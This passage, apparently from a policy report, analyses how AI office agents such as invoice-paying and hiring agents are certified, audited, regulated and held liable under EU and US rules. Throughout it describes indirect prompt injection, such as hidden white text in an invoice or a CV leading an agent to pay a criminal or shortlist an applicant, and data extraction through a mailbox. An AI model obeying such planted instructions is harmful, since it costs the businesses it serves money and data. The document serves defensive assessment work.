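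The standard meant to support Article 15(5) is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) went out for comment in May, and its catalogue entry lists January 12, 2027 as the publication date. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took public comments until July 15. Once the Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system that conforms to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Until then, a builder can use the draft as guidance but gets no legal benefit from following it.

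The draft explicitly covers indirect prompt injection, which it defines as embedding instructions in data that an AI system later processes. It mentions documents and web content as sources of such data. It also has clauses on red-team testing and on how much testers should assume an attacker knows. That assumption made a large difference in the experiments on published defences.

The draft's coverage looks uneven. For five kinds of attack, including data poisoning, it has separate instructions on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. Threats related to generative models, the kind office agents use, get one clause of about a page. The clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with four other headings, so it is unlikely to set limits for particular attacks. The introduction also lets providers substitute other measures for techniques that are not "reasonably attainable",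 if they justify this in their documentation.

Comments on the draft may not change the first edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that, as a temporary measure, AI standards could skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, in which case comments from the enquiry would be held for the next version. If an expert objected in July that the page on generative models lacked detail, the standard could still be published with that page unchanged.

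The work is also hard for outsiders to follow. On November 27, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called for more openness, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). A buyer in Germany must pay at least €149.80 to read the draft.

CEN and CENELEC say the standard can also apply to systems that are not high-risk. The manufacturer could therefore require compliance with it in its contract for the invoice agent, ideally with its own limit on wrongful payments.

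### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's other law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, whatever their purpose. Whether it covers the invoice agent depends on how the builder delivers it. A program that the builder supplies for the manufacturer to install is a product under the act, and any cloud functions the program needs are part of that product if the builder is responsible for them. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of a cloud service for managing a smart lock remotely.

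An agent that employees use only through a website is generally a service, which the act does not cover. If two builders sold agents with the same model, tools and weaknesses, one as an installed program and the other through a website, only the first would therefore have to assess its agent. An agent that a manufacturer builds for its own use is also outside the act, because nobody places it on the market.

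The act's assessment routes depend on the product's category:

- For most products, the manufacturer of the product assesses itself.
- For "important" products in class I, such as browsers and password managers, it can assess itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable European certification scheme. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor.
- Class II products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment or European certification.
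- For "critical" products, such as smartcards, the Commission can make certification compulsory.

An invoice agent belongs in the first group. A product's main function determines its category, so an agent that can open web pages does not count as a browser. But a browser with a built-in agent is still an important product, and an email agent whose main job is to find and quarantine malware would be one too.

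The act requires products to have a level of security appropriate to their risks and, subject to a risk assessment, no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. These requirements do not mention prompt injection. No agent that reads outside documents could meet the vulnerability requirement if it were read literally, and the UK code's demand that AI systems withstand adversarial attacks has a similar problem. Authorities will probably look at whether the builder fixed the specific weaknesses it knew about and limited the damage from the rest.

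Part of the act has applied since September 11, 2026. A builder that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and an agent that pays a criminal because of white text in an invoice seems to have one. EchoLeak would not have triggered the reporting duty even if the act had covered Copilot, because there is no evidence that criminals exploited it.

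The rest of the act, including the duty to assess products before sale, applies from December 11, 2027. Its standards are further along than those for AI. The Commission says the first came out on November 18, 2026, with more than 30 others in preparation. ETSI, which also turned the UK code into a standard, had begun the approval process for 17 of them in August, according to *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026).

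### How compliance with one act counts under the other

A hiring agent with an installed program would fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. To save the builder from proving the same thing twice, the AI Act now treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* gives August 2, 2026 as the date this provision took effect, although the Article 15 requirements won't apply until December 2027.

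One of the conditions is that the builder's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. A declaration that covered encrypted connections and software updates but left out hidden instructions in CVs would not be enough. The builder still has to protect against this attack, but can document the protection in one set of documents.

When the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act both apply, the AI Act's procedure normally governs the assessment, so the builder of an ordinary hiring agent can do its own assessment for both. If the agent is also an important or critical product that needs an outside assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act, the builder cannot avoid that assessment by choosing the AI Act's internal control.

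The table applies both laws to three typical agents, assuming each does only the job described.

| Agent | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | Outside assessment under these acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays supplier invoices | Not high-risk; Article 15(5) does not apply | Covers an installed product; self-assessment | None |
| Screens job applications | High-risk; internal control from December 2, 2027 | Covers an installed product; the AI Act's procedure serves for both | None |
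| Triages general email | Not high-risk, unless it takes on a use such as ranking applicants | Covers an installed product; self-assessment, unless its main function puts it in an important category | Normally none; possible for a malware filter |

If the builders supply all three agents only through a website, the hiring agent is the only one that either act requires anyone to assess. No EU law requires a certificate for the invoice agent, although a criminal would gain much more from hijacking it than from hijacking the hiring agent.

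### Selling an agent to the US government

No US federal law requires a builder to certify an agent it sells to private companies. Federal agencies, however, normally have to use cloud services approved through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). FedRAMP would ordinarily apply if an agency wanted to use the invoice agent hosted on the builder's servers. If the agency runs the agent on its own computers, the agency has to authorise the system under its general security rules instead.

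FedRAMP's traditional requirements come from SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that still lacks an overlay for agents. An independent assessor examines the service's controls and tries to break in. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance for these penetration tests covers attacks such as phishing the provider's staff and getting from one customer's data to another's, but not hostile documents that an AI model reads. In 2025 FedRAMP introduced a faster route called 20x and gave priority to AI assistants for routine federal work, but agencies get no additional information about prompt injection from the faster approval.

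FedRAMP approval, like a SOC 2 report, is therefore good evidence about the service that hosts an agent but weak evidence about how the agent behaves.

In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, and provide monitoring and human oversight. AI is high-impact mainly when its output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agent that helps decide disability claims would probably qualify, but one that pays an agency's stationery bills probably would not. A companion memo covers how agencies should buy AI. Neither memo requires a vendor to have its agent certified, although an agency can ask for attack-test results in its contract.

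### State laws on frontier developers

Several US states have passed AI safety laws that a buyer could mistake for rules on agents. Illinois has the strictest law on outside review. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits apply to large frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. The builder of the invoice agent rents its model, so the law does not apply to that builder.

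California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts New York's revenue threshold at $500 million a year. California's law concerns catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With a $50,000 payment cap, a hijacked invoice that reached all 200 of the builder's customers would cost about $10 million, or 1 percent of California's damage threshold.

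Once the Illinois audits begin, a model developer may show customers its audit report. The report could help a builder choose a supplier, but the auditor will not have examined the builder's payment tool, account check or handling of PDFs.

In New York City, an employer may not use an AI agent or other automated tool that substantially assists or replaces a hiring decision unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The audit does not test whether an applicant can reach the shortlist by using hidden text, so an agent could pass it and still be easy to manipulate.

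### Financial regulators

Financial regulators have begun to address agents, mostly through guidance. FINRA, the federally supervised body that oversees American brokerages, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended to give them. It suggested that firms consider monitoring what agents can access, recording their actions and deciding where a person should be involved. Such records would be useful after a wrongful payment, but FINRA did not require brokerages to obtain a certificate.

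The Financial Stability Board, whose consultation AIUC answered, advises national authorities and cannot impose rules on a bank. If a national regulator adopted AIUC's suggestions, banks might have to ask vendors for the evidence package AIUC described. For now, a bank that wants this evidence has to negotiate for it, as the manufacturer does.

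## Who certifies, who oversees the certifiers and who answers for failure

No law requires an outside assessor to examine the invoice agent, so the manufacturer has to rely on assessors that the builder chose and paid. The manufacturer needs to know who can stop a careless assessor from issuing more certificates, and who pays if a certified agent sends $50,000 to a criminal.

### Four chains of authority

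| Arrangement | Who pays the assessor | Who can withdraw the assessor's authority | Where a buyer can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The builder | The national accreditation body, such as ANAB or UKAS | The certification body, then the accreditation body |
| SOC 2 report | The builder | The state board that licensed the accountants | The state board, or the AICPA if the accountant is a member |
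| AIUC-1 certificate | The builder | AIUC | The audit firm or AIUC |
| Assessment by an EU notified body | The provider of the product | The member state's notifying authority | The notified body or its notifying authority; the market surveillance authority for complaints about the product |

ISO and its partner organisation, the IEC, write ISO/IEC 42001 but don't certify anyone against it. Certification bodies such as BSI certify organisations, and national accreditation bodies assess the certification bodies. They can use ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) as their criteria. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements, which helps a certificate issued in one country be accepted in another.

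A certification body can suspend or withdraw the builder's certificate, or reduce its scope. But if the manufacturer complains, it has to show that the certification was flawed. A hijacked invoice isn't enough to prove that, because the builder may have had the risk assessment, test target and signature that the auditors came to check.

The AICPA writes the SOC 2 criteria, but only a state board can take away an accountant's licence. Accounting firms that do SOC 2 work also undergo peer review, usually every three years, in which another firm inspects a sample of their engagements. The firm under review normally chooses and pays its reviewer, which creates the same conflict of interest as when a company chooses and pays its auditor.

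No outside body oversees AIUC's decisions about its auditors and certificates. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that calling the framework a "standard" therefore rests on AIUC's own authority. HITRUST similarly approves its external assessors and issues the certificates. An accounting firm that audits for AIUC answers to its state board for professional conduct, but the board has no power over AIUC.

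Notified bodies get their authority from governments. A member state's notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a body's designation, and the European Commission can investigate if it doubts a body's competence. Market surveillance authorities can also order an unsafe product off the market. None of this helps the buyer of the invoice agent, because that agent doesn't need to be assessed by a notified body.

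### What happened when auditors stopped working for their clients

In all four arrangements, the company under assessment pays the assessor. The best test of whether this matters is a two-year experiment on pollution from 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

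Gujarat already required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for false reports.

The safeguards appeared not to be working. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480 at the time) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

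The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
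4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these "backchecks". The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7 percent of readings for airborne particles as over the legal limit, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

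Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the false-report rate fell to about 5 percent. Some firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so the new system didn't simply attract more honest firms.

Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

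The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There is some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes needed one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor that could still choose its clients would profit from a reputation for leniency. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator issued new guidelines requiring random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

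### How far an agent resembles a factory

The builder of an agent chooses its audit firm, and the firm wants repeat business. The same arrangement caused trouble in Gujarat. The buyer also seldom sees enough of the audit to judge it. Accreditation alone may not be enough, because the trouble in Gujarat arose even though auditors were officially certified and could lose their certification for cheating.

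The biggest difference is in measurement, because two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, while two competent teams that attack the same agent may not. NIST's own attacks raised the hijack rate from 11 to 81 percent, though nobody had falsified the lower figure. A second tester may find more weaknesses than the first because it has more skill or a larger budget.

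A backcheck of an agent would therefore need two parts. The first would test the auditor's honesty. If the auditor reported that none of 500 hostile invoices succeeded, a second tester would rerun those invoices on a saved copy of the same agent version. If 25 succeeded, luck would be a very poor explanation for the auditor's result, since at a true success rate of 5 percent the chance of all 500 failing is less than one in 100 billion. In the second part, the tester would write new attacks to find out whether the original test was good enough. Backchecking an agent is in one respect easier than backchecking a factory, because a saved copy of an agent doesn't change between visits.

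Infrequent rechecks can deter cheating. If a scheme rechecked a random 20 percent of audits, a firm that cut corners when auditing ten agents would have an 89 percent chance of having at least one of those audits rechecked (1 − 0.8^10).

Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for agents than it was for Gujarat's plants. The plants faced closure if they didn't submit an audit, although about 30 percent still submitted none in a given year. An agent builder that dislikes its assigned auditor can leave a voluntary scheme and get a different certificate. The plants cleaned up because a regulator could punish them. For the invoice agent, that pressure would have to come from buyers and insurers, who could refuse weak agents or charge more to cover them.

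The experiment is strong evidence that assessors who depend on their clients may report falsely, and that changing who chooses, pays and checks them can greatly reduce false reporting. It doesn't show how common false reports are in AI assurance, and nobody appears to have published similar backchecks for agents.

### Licensed verification organisations

The proposal with the most political support would have governments approve "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). Its main promoter is the nonprofit Fathom. In the version described in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), AI companies would volunteer for certification by an IVO and get some protection from liability in return.

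California passed a weaker version, SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set out how an organisation can become an IVO and lose that status. Possible grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

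Participation is voluntary and no longer brings liability protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the builder could show the judge an audit under a standard the agency has identified. The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the builder could not use it to have the case thrown out. The agency must also state publicly that it doesn't endorse any AI system.

SB 813 deals with only part of the problem seen in Gujarat. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. But the company can still choose its IVO, so a reputation for leniency could bring in business. The law doesn't require random assignment or backchecks.

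A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit, which is one that assesses controls needed to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), people will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General. Complaints about licensed accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy. This would give buyers a public place to complain, but an AIUC-1 audit of an invoice agent would not normally count as a covered audit.

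The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, objecting that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A builder that sells in every state could have to pay for several audits of the same agent. To limit such duplication, SB 813 requires the agency to accept equivalent existing audits where practicable. OpenAI supported both bills.

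Other governments have gone less far. Fathom (2026) announced in April that Virginia had ordered a study of the idea, and Connecticut's legislature later passed a voluntary pilot. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June under which CAISI would license IVOs to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk. An IVO would report a dangerous or non-compliant system to the US Attorney General and to participating states, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The draft would also override state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

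In July, Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits. The bill concerns the developers of the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Like the June draft, it would not cover the builder of the invoice agent.

### Audit institutes, government testers and insurers

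Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. He argues, in Fortune's (2026) summary, that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework. AVERI is a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing and helps set standards for it, but doesn't carry out audits. The Decoder reported that it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

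*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper published with the launch, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A similar label on an agent's certificate would be useful to show buyers whether the assessor had a week of access through a chat window or full access to the code and logs.

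AVERI's main difficulty is access. Outside auditors of AI systems usually get only the public interface, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, and AVERI can't force a company to open its records. Brundage also wants auditors to examine whole organisations, not just individual models (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). That could reveal whether a developer hides bad test results, but the buyer of an invoice agent would still need someone to test the agent itself.

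Government testers don't need to please the companies they test. The NIST office that wrote the 81 percent attacks and the UK AI Security Institute could in principle test commercial agents. In June, the House science committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to put the NIST office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Neither body certifies office agents, though, and capacity would be a serious problem if they started, because testing 1,000 agents every quarter would mean 4,000 tests a year. A public office could more realistically do the backchecks and leave the first round to private firms.

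AIUC is the main example of an insurer promoting certification, but it has a financial reason to be strict only about losses it covers. If a policy makes the builder pay the first $10,000 of any loss and the payment system caps each payment at $5,000, the insurer pays nothing for a single hijacking, so it has little reason to test for isolated thefts.

### The evidence behind one wrongful payment

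Even a fully independent certifier depends on records held by several companies. The Frontier Model Forum recommends tailoring security guidance to what each party controls, and it includes tool providers, outside services and users among the parties.

Suppose the invoice agent follows instructions hidden in white text in a PDF and pays $50,000 to an account the supplier has never used. Only the model developer knows whether it changed the model that week, how it trained that version to treat instructions in documents, and whether it had seen the same attack elsewhere. The developer can also rerun that exact version after withdrawing it from sale.

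The builder holds the text its software sent to the model, including the hidden passage, along with the filter's result and the list of tool calls. Only the builder can search every customer's records for the same invoice. If it bought its PDF reader from another firm, it may need that firm's help to explain why the reader extracted invisible text.

The manufacturer knows how it set up the agent. It can show who raised the payment limit, whether the account check was on, and how long an employee looked at the payment before releasing it. It can also ask the supplier whether a criminal took over the supplier's mailbox, which neither technology company can easily find out.

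These records have to last long enough to be useful. If the builder deletes its logs after 30 days and the supplier first asks about the missing payment after 45, the manufacturer may never be able to prove that an injection happened. A buyer can require longer storage in the contract, and an assessor can check that the logs still exist.

### Who bears the loss

The manufacturer bears the loss at first, because the money left its account and it still owes the supplier. Blaming the software is unlikely to help. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. There appears to be no reported decision on a payment agent hijacked by hidden text, so the closest guidance comes from cases in which criminals deceived people.

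Banks are usually a poor source of compensation. Under the commercial code that US states share, a bank can generally rely on the account number in a payment order even if the name doesn't match, unless it knows about the mismatch. In *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025), a company sent more than $550,000 to a criminal who posed as its supplier and gave it new bank details. A federal appeals court ruled for the credit union that held the criminal's account because the credit union hadn't actually known of the mismatch.

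The supplier may have to share the loss if its own carelessness contributed. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker got into a car dealer's email account and sent the buyer of 20 vehicles false payment details. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial court to weigh each side's failure to take reasonable care. A manufacturer could argue that the supplier was careless if the hostile invoice came from the supplier's real mailbox, but not if a criminal had only copied the supplier's logo.

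Whether the builder pays depends mostly on the contract. Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability, often to a year's fees. If the manufacturer pays $30,000 a year for the agent, it would bear at least $20,000 of a $50,000 loss under such a limit. To recover the rest, it would also have to show that the builder broke a promise. That is hard if the promise was "reasonable security" and the builder can produce three certificates, but a promise of "no payment to an account that is not on file" is easy to check.

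The builder has a similar problem with the model developer. If one hostile invoice hit all 200 of its customers, the builder could owe them up to $6 million under those limits. If its contract with the developer capped recovery at $500,000, it would have to cover the other $5.5 million itself. A small builder might go bankrupt before it paid its customers.

The manufacturer's own crime insurance may or may not cover the loss. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that computer-fraud insurance covered American Tooling Center, a Michigan manufacturer that had paid about $834,000 to someone posing as a supplier by email. In 2016 another appeals court had denied such cover to the oil company Apache in a similar fraud, because the email was only incidental to payments that Apache itself had authorised. Insurers now often sell separate cover for deception, but many policies pay only if the criminal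 deceived an employee. An AI agent isn't an employee, so a manufacturer that automates its payments should ask the insurer to amend that wording.

New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and start to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, but they compensate individuals, not companies that lose money.

Certifiers rarely pay for failures either. ISO/IEC requires certification bodies to carry insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to their clients' turnover, but says this cover "is not product liability". It applies to damage connected with failures to follow ISO/IEC 42001. The certification body's contract is with the builder.

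*Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017) concerned a French company that had made breast implants from industrial silicone, and TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had assessed its quality system. The EU's highest court found that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or inspect the implants, but had to act on evidence that they might not comply. National law would decide whether patients could claim compensation. The EU's later rules for medical devices require surprise visits.

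The manufacturer's best protection is therefore a contract that assigns the loss according to what each company controls. For example, the builder could agree to pay if the agent sends money to an unlisted account while the account check is on, and the manufacturer could accept the loss if its staff had switched the check off. Both companies would need a tamper-proof log of when the check was on or off.

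## Keeping a certificate valid when the agent changes

An invoice agent can stop matching its certificate in several ways, and a log of the account check would record only one of them. The builder may move to a newer model, rewrite the standing instructions or connect another source of documents. The manufacturer may raise a payment limit without telling the builder. The agent can also become easier to hijack even if nobody changes it, because criminals keep finding better attacks. NIST's proof about guardrails gives no reason to expect those attacks to run out.

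AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, filed with the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, defines a change as material if it could reasonably alter the system's risk, the effectiveness of a control, the limits within which the company approved the system, or an earlier assurance conclusion. The examples range from a new model version to a near miss. AIUC recommends working out which controls and tests a change affects and repeating only those, as long as the company can show the rest of the system is unaffected.

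That is advice to banks and their regulators. The AIUC-1 standard requires formal approval for a shorter list of changes: model selection, material changes to the standing instructions, adding or removing guardrails, changes to the user's workflow, and other changes with a large effect, such as one that shifts evaluation results by 10 percent.

### A new model version

If the builder replaces the agent's model with the developer's next version, it needs new figures for everything that depends on the model's behaviour, above all the attack success rate and the share of genuine invoices the agent pays correctly. The old figures are a poor guide. In PromptArmor's tests, Grok 4.7's attack success rate was little more than a third of Grok 4.5's, and another update could just as easily raise the rate. The account check and the payment cap run outside the model, so the builder only has to confirm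 that the new model's payments still go through them.

AIUC-1 requires the builder to test the agent internally before deploying a change that needs approval. It doesn't require outside testers to attack the new version until the next quarterly round, so the manufacturer may use a version that only the builder has tested for up to three months.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to reassess its AI risks when it plans or undergoes a significant change. The agent's builder decides whether a new model counts as a significant change and what testing should follow, and the auditors check at the next surveillance audit whether the builder followed its own procedure.

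SOC 2 has no retest rule, but the accountant may sample the change and check that the builder tested and approved it as its controls require. For a Type II report, the builder must also describe significant changes to the system during the period. The AICPA has proposed an update to the criteria for these descriptions (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). A separate draft of the main SOC 2 criteria adds points of focus on model monitoring and prompt manipulation. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), though companies may adopt them earlier.

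The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, meaning a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The invoice agent isn't high-risk, so the rule doesn't apply to it. The builder of a hiring agent could include regular model updates, and the tests it will run on each, in its first assessment. It would then have a good argument that an update is not a substantial modification. If an authority disagreed, the builder would normally carry out the new assessment itself.

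### Access to a shared mailbox

Until now the agent has read only invoices that suppliers send to a dedicated address. The manufacturer now connects it to the accounts department's shared mailbox so that it can answer suppliers' questions about late payments. Hostile text can then arrive in an email body, a quoted reply or a forwarded thread, and the agent can access correspondence that would be useful to a competitor or a thief.

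The tester therefore needs to plant instructions in each of these places and try to extract data, as in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, and to check whom the agent can email. The earlier invoice tests remain valid only if the agent starts each invoice with an empty context, free of anything it read in the mailbox.

AIUC-1's list of changes that need approval doesn't mention data sources or tools. The builder could treat the mailbox as a change to the user's workflow, which is on the list, or as just a setting. A bank that followed AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board would have to reassess the agent, because that advice explicitly covers data sources, tools and connected systems.

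The 10 percent threshold in the example can miss a large increase in successful attacks. If the agent resisted 99 percent of test attacks before the change and 90 percent afterwards, its score would fall by about 9 percent, which is below the threshold, but attacks would succeed ten times as often. A builder should set its threshold on the attack success rate. It should also compare each release with the version the assessor tested, because small changes over a year can add up to a large one.

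When the manufacturer connects the mailbox on its own, the builder may never find out. The builder's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 report provide little information about settings that customers control. If the agent starts ranking job applications that arrive in the mailbox, the manufacturer takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act.

### A higher payment limit

Raising the cap on each payment from $5,000 to $50,000 doesn't change the model, so rerunning the same attacks would produce roughly the same success rate. But each successful attack would cost more, and under the earlier assumptions the upper bound on the expected annual loss would rise from $3,600 to $36,000.

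The retest can be short. An assessor uses the agent's credentials to request payments of $49,999 and $50,001, then checks that the daily limit and the threshold for human approval still suit the new cap. But the next round of attack tests should be harder, because a criminal who wouldn't spend $10,000 to find a working attack for a $5,000 payment might well spend it for a $50,000 payment.

AIUC-1 requires a transaction cap but sets no amount, so the agent complies before and after the change. The table summarises all three changes.

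| Change | What to retest | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AI Act's rule on substantial modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Attack success rate, task completion, connection to outside controls | Internal test before release; outside test at the next quarterly round | New risk assessment if the builder considers the change significant | No retest; the accountant may sample the approval | Does not apply to the invoice agent |
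| Shared mailbox | Attacks through email, data leaks, permitted recipients | Unclear; not on the list of changes by name | As above, if the builder makes the change | As above, if the builder makes the change | Does not apply unless the agent takes on a high-risk use |
| Higher payment limit | The cap, daily limit and approval threshold | No named trigger; any cap complies | New approval of the remaining risk if the old approval assumed the lower cap | No retest; the accountant may sample the approval if the builder sets the limit | Does not apply |

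### How soon upkeep would catch a problem

Suppose a new model raises the attack success rate to 1 percent just after an assessment, 100 hostile invoices arrive each month, and nothing outside the model stops the payments. The manufacturer would make about three wrongful payments before the next test if testing is quarterly, and about twelve if it is annual.

StartISO's training course *Maintaining Compliance* puts the first ISO/IEC 42001 surveillance audit at 9 to 12 months after certification and the second at 21 to 24 months. Even then, an audit may not catch a problem introduced by a change to the agent, because auditors review the management system and don't test the agent with attacks.

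AIUC's quarterly tests are far more likely to catch a deterioration. Fieldguide, one of the certified vendors, justifies the schedule by pointing out that companies constantly update models and adjust prompts. Larger tests can detect smaller deteriorations. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. If a retest included 417 independent injection attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of hijacking the agent, the chance of seeing no hijacks would be only 1.5 percent. If each attempt had a 0.1 percent chance, it would be 66 percent.

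Automated evidence feeds are faster but cover less. Software reads settings and records from the builder's systems and flags any that no longer match a required control. SafeBase (2026) advertises continuous control monitoring and evidence collection for AIUC-1 through the compliance platform Drata. If an engineer switched off the account check in March, such a feed could raise an alert the same day, provided it was connected to that setting. It would not detect that a new model was easier to deceive than the previous one.

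Continuously monitoring the agent can cover part of that gap. The builder might feed 20 decoy invoices a day to a copy of the running version that moves no real money. If each decoy had a 1 percent chance of hijacking the agent, the builder would have a 95 percent chance of seeing a hijack within 15 days. But the decoys contain attacks the builder already knows, so outsiders still have to write new ones.

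Schellman says an AIUC-1 assessment takes most organisations around four to eight weeks, but gives no price. A builder that released a new version every month and repeated the assessment each time would need 48 to 96 weeks of assessment a year, so retesting just what changed is the only practical option for most releases.

The builder also depends on the model developer to maintain the model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* direct auditors to check that audits cover model updates and that the frequency of audits depends on the model's risk.

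### From a wrongful payment to a withdrawn certificate

Suppose the manufacturer's bank queries a payment, and staff find hidden text in the invoice for it. They turn off automatic payments, save the invoice and the logs, and tell the builder. AIUC-1 requires the builder to have a breach plan with a named person in charge, procedures for notifying others and steps for preserving evidence. Its examples of notification refer to "applicable privacy laws", but a wrongful payment may expose no personal data. The requirement also doesn't mention telling AIUC or the auditor, so a buyer should put both duties in the contract.

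In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which contains ten voluntary practices, from technical controls to notifying the government and informing the public. The guidance leaves a different gap because its main category, the "SI control incident", excludes actions caused by prompt injection, such as the hijacked payment. If an agent sent $50,000 to the wrong account on its own initiative, that would count, because the guidance lists unauthorised financial transactions among its examples.

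The hijacked payment could still count as a cybersecurity incident under NIST's older definition, in which case ordinary incident guidance would apply. But on the first day, a company may not know whether the agent made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions, so it needs one plan for both. Several of the practices are useful either way, including being able to stop an agent quickly, running regular drills, and having a channel for outsiders to report problems.

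Before restoring automatic payments, the builder reruns the invoice whose attack succeeded, along with variations that its engineers did not use to repair the filter. An outsider should write some of these variations. Schellman says AIUC's team helps companies close gaps before certification. If that team also advised on repairs after an incident, AIUC would be testing repairs its own team had advised on.

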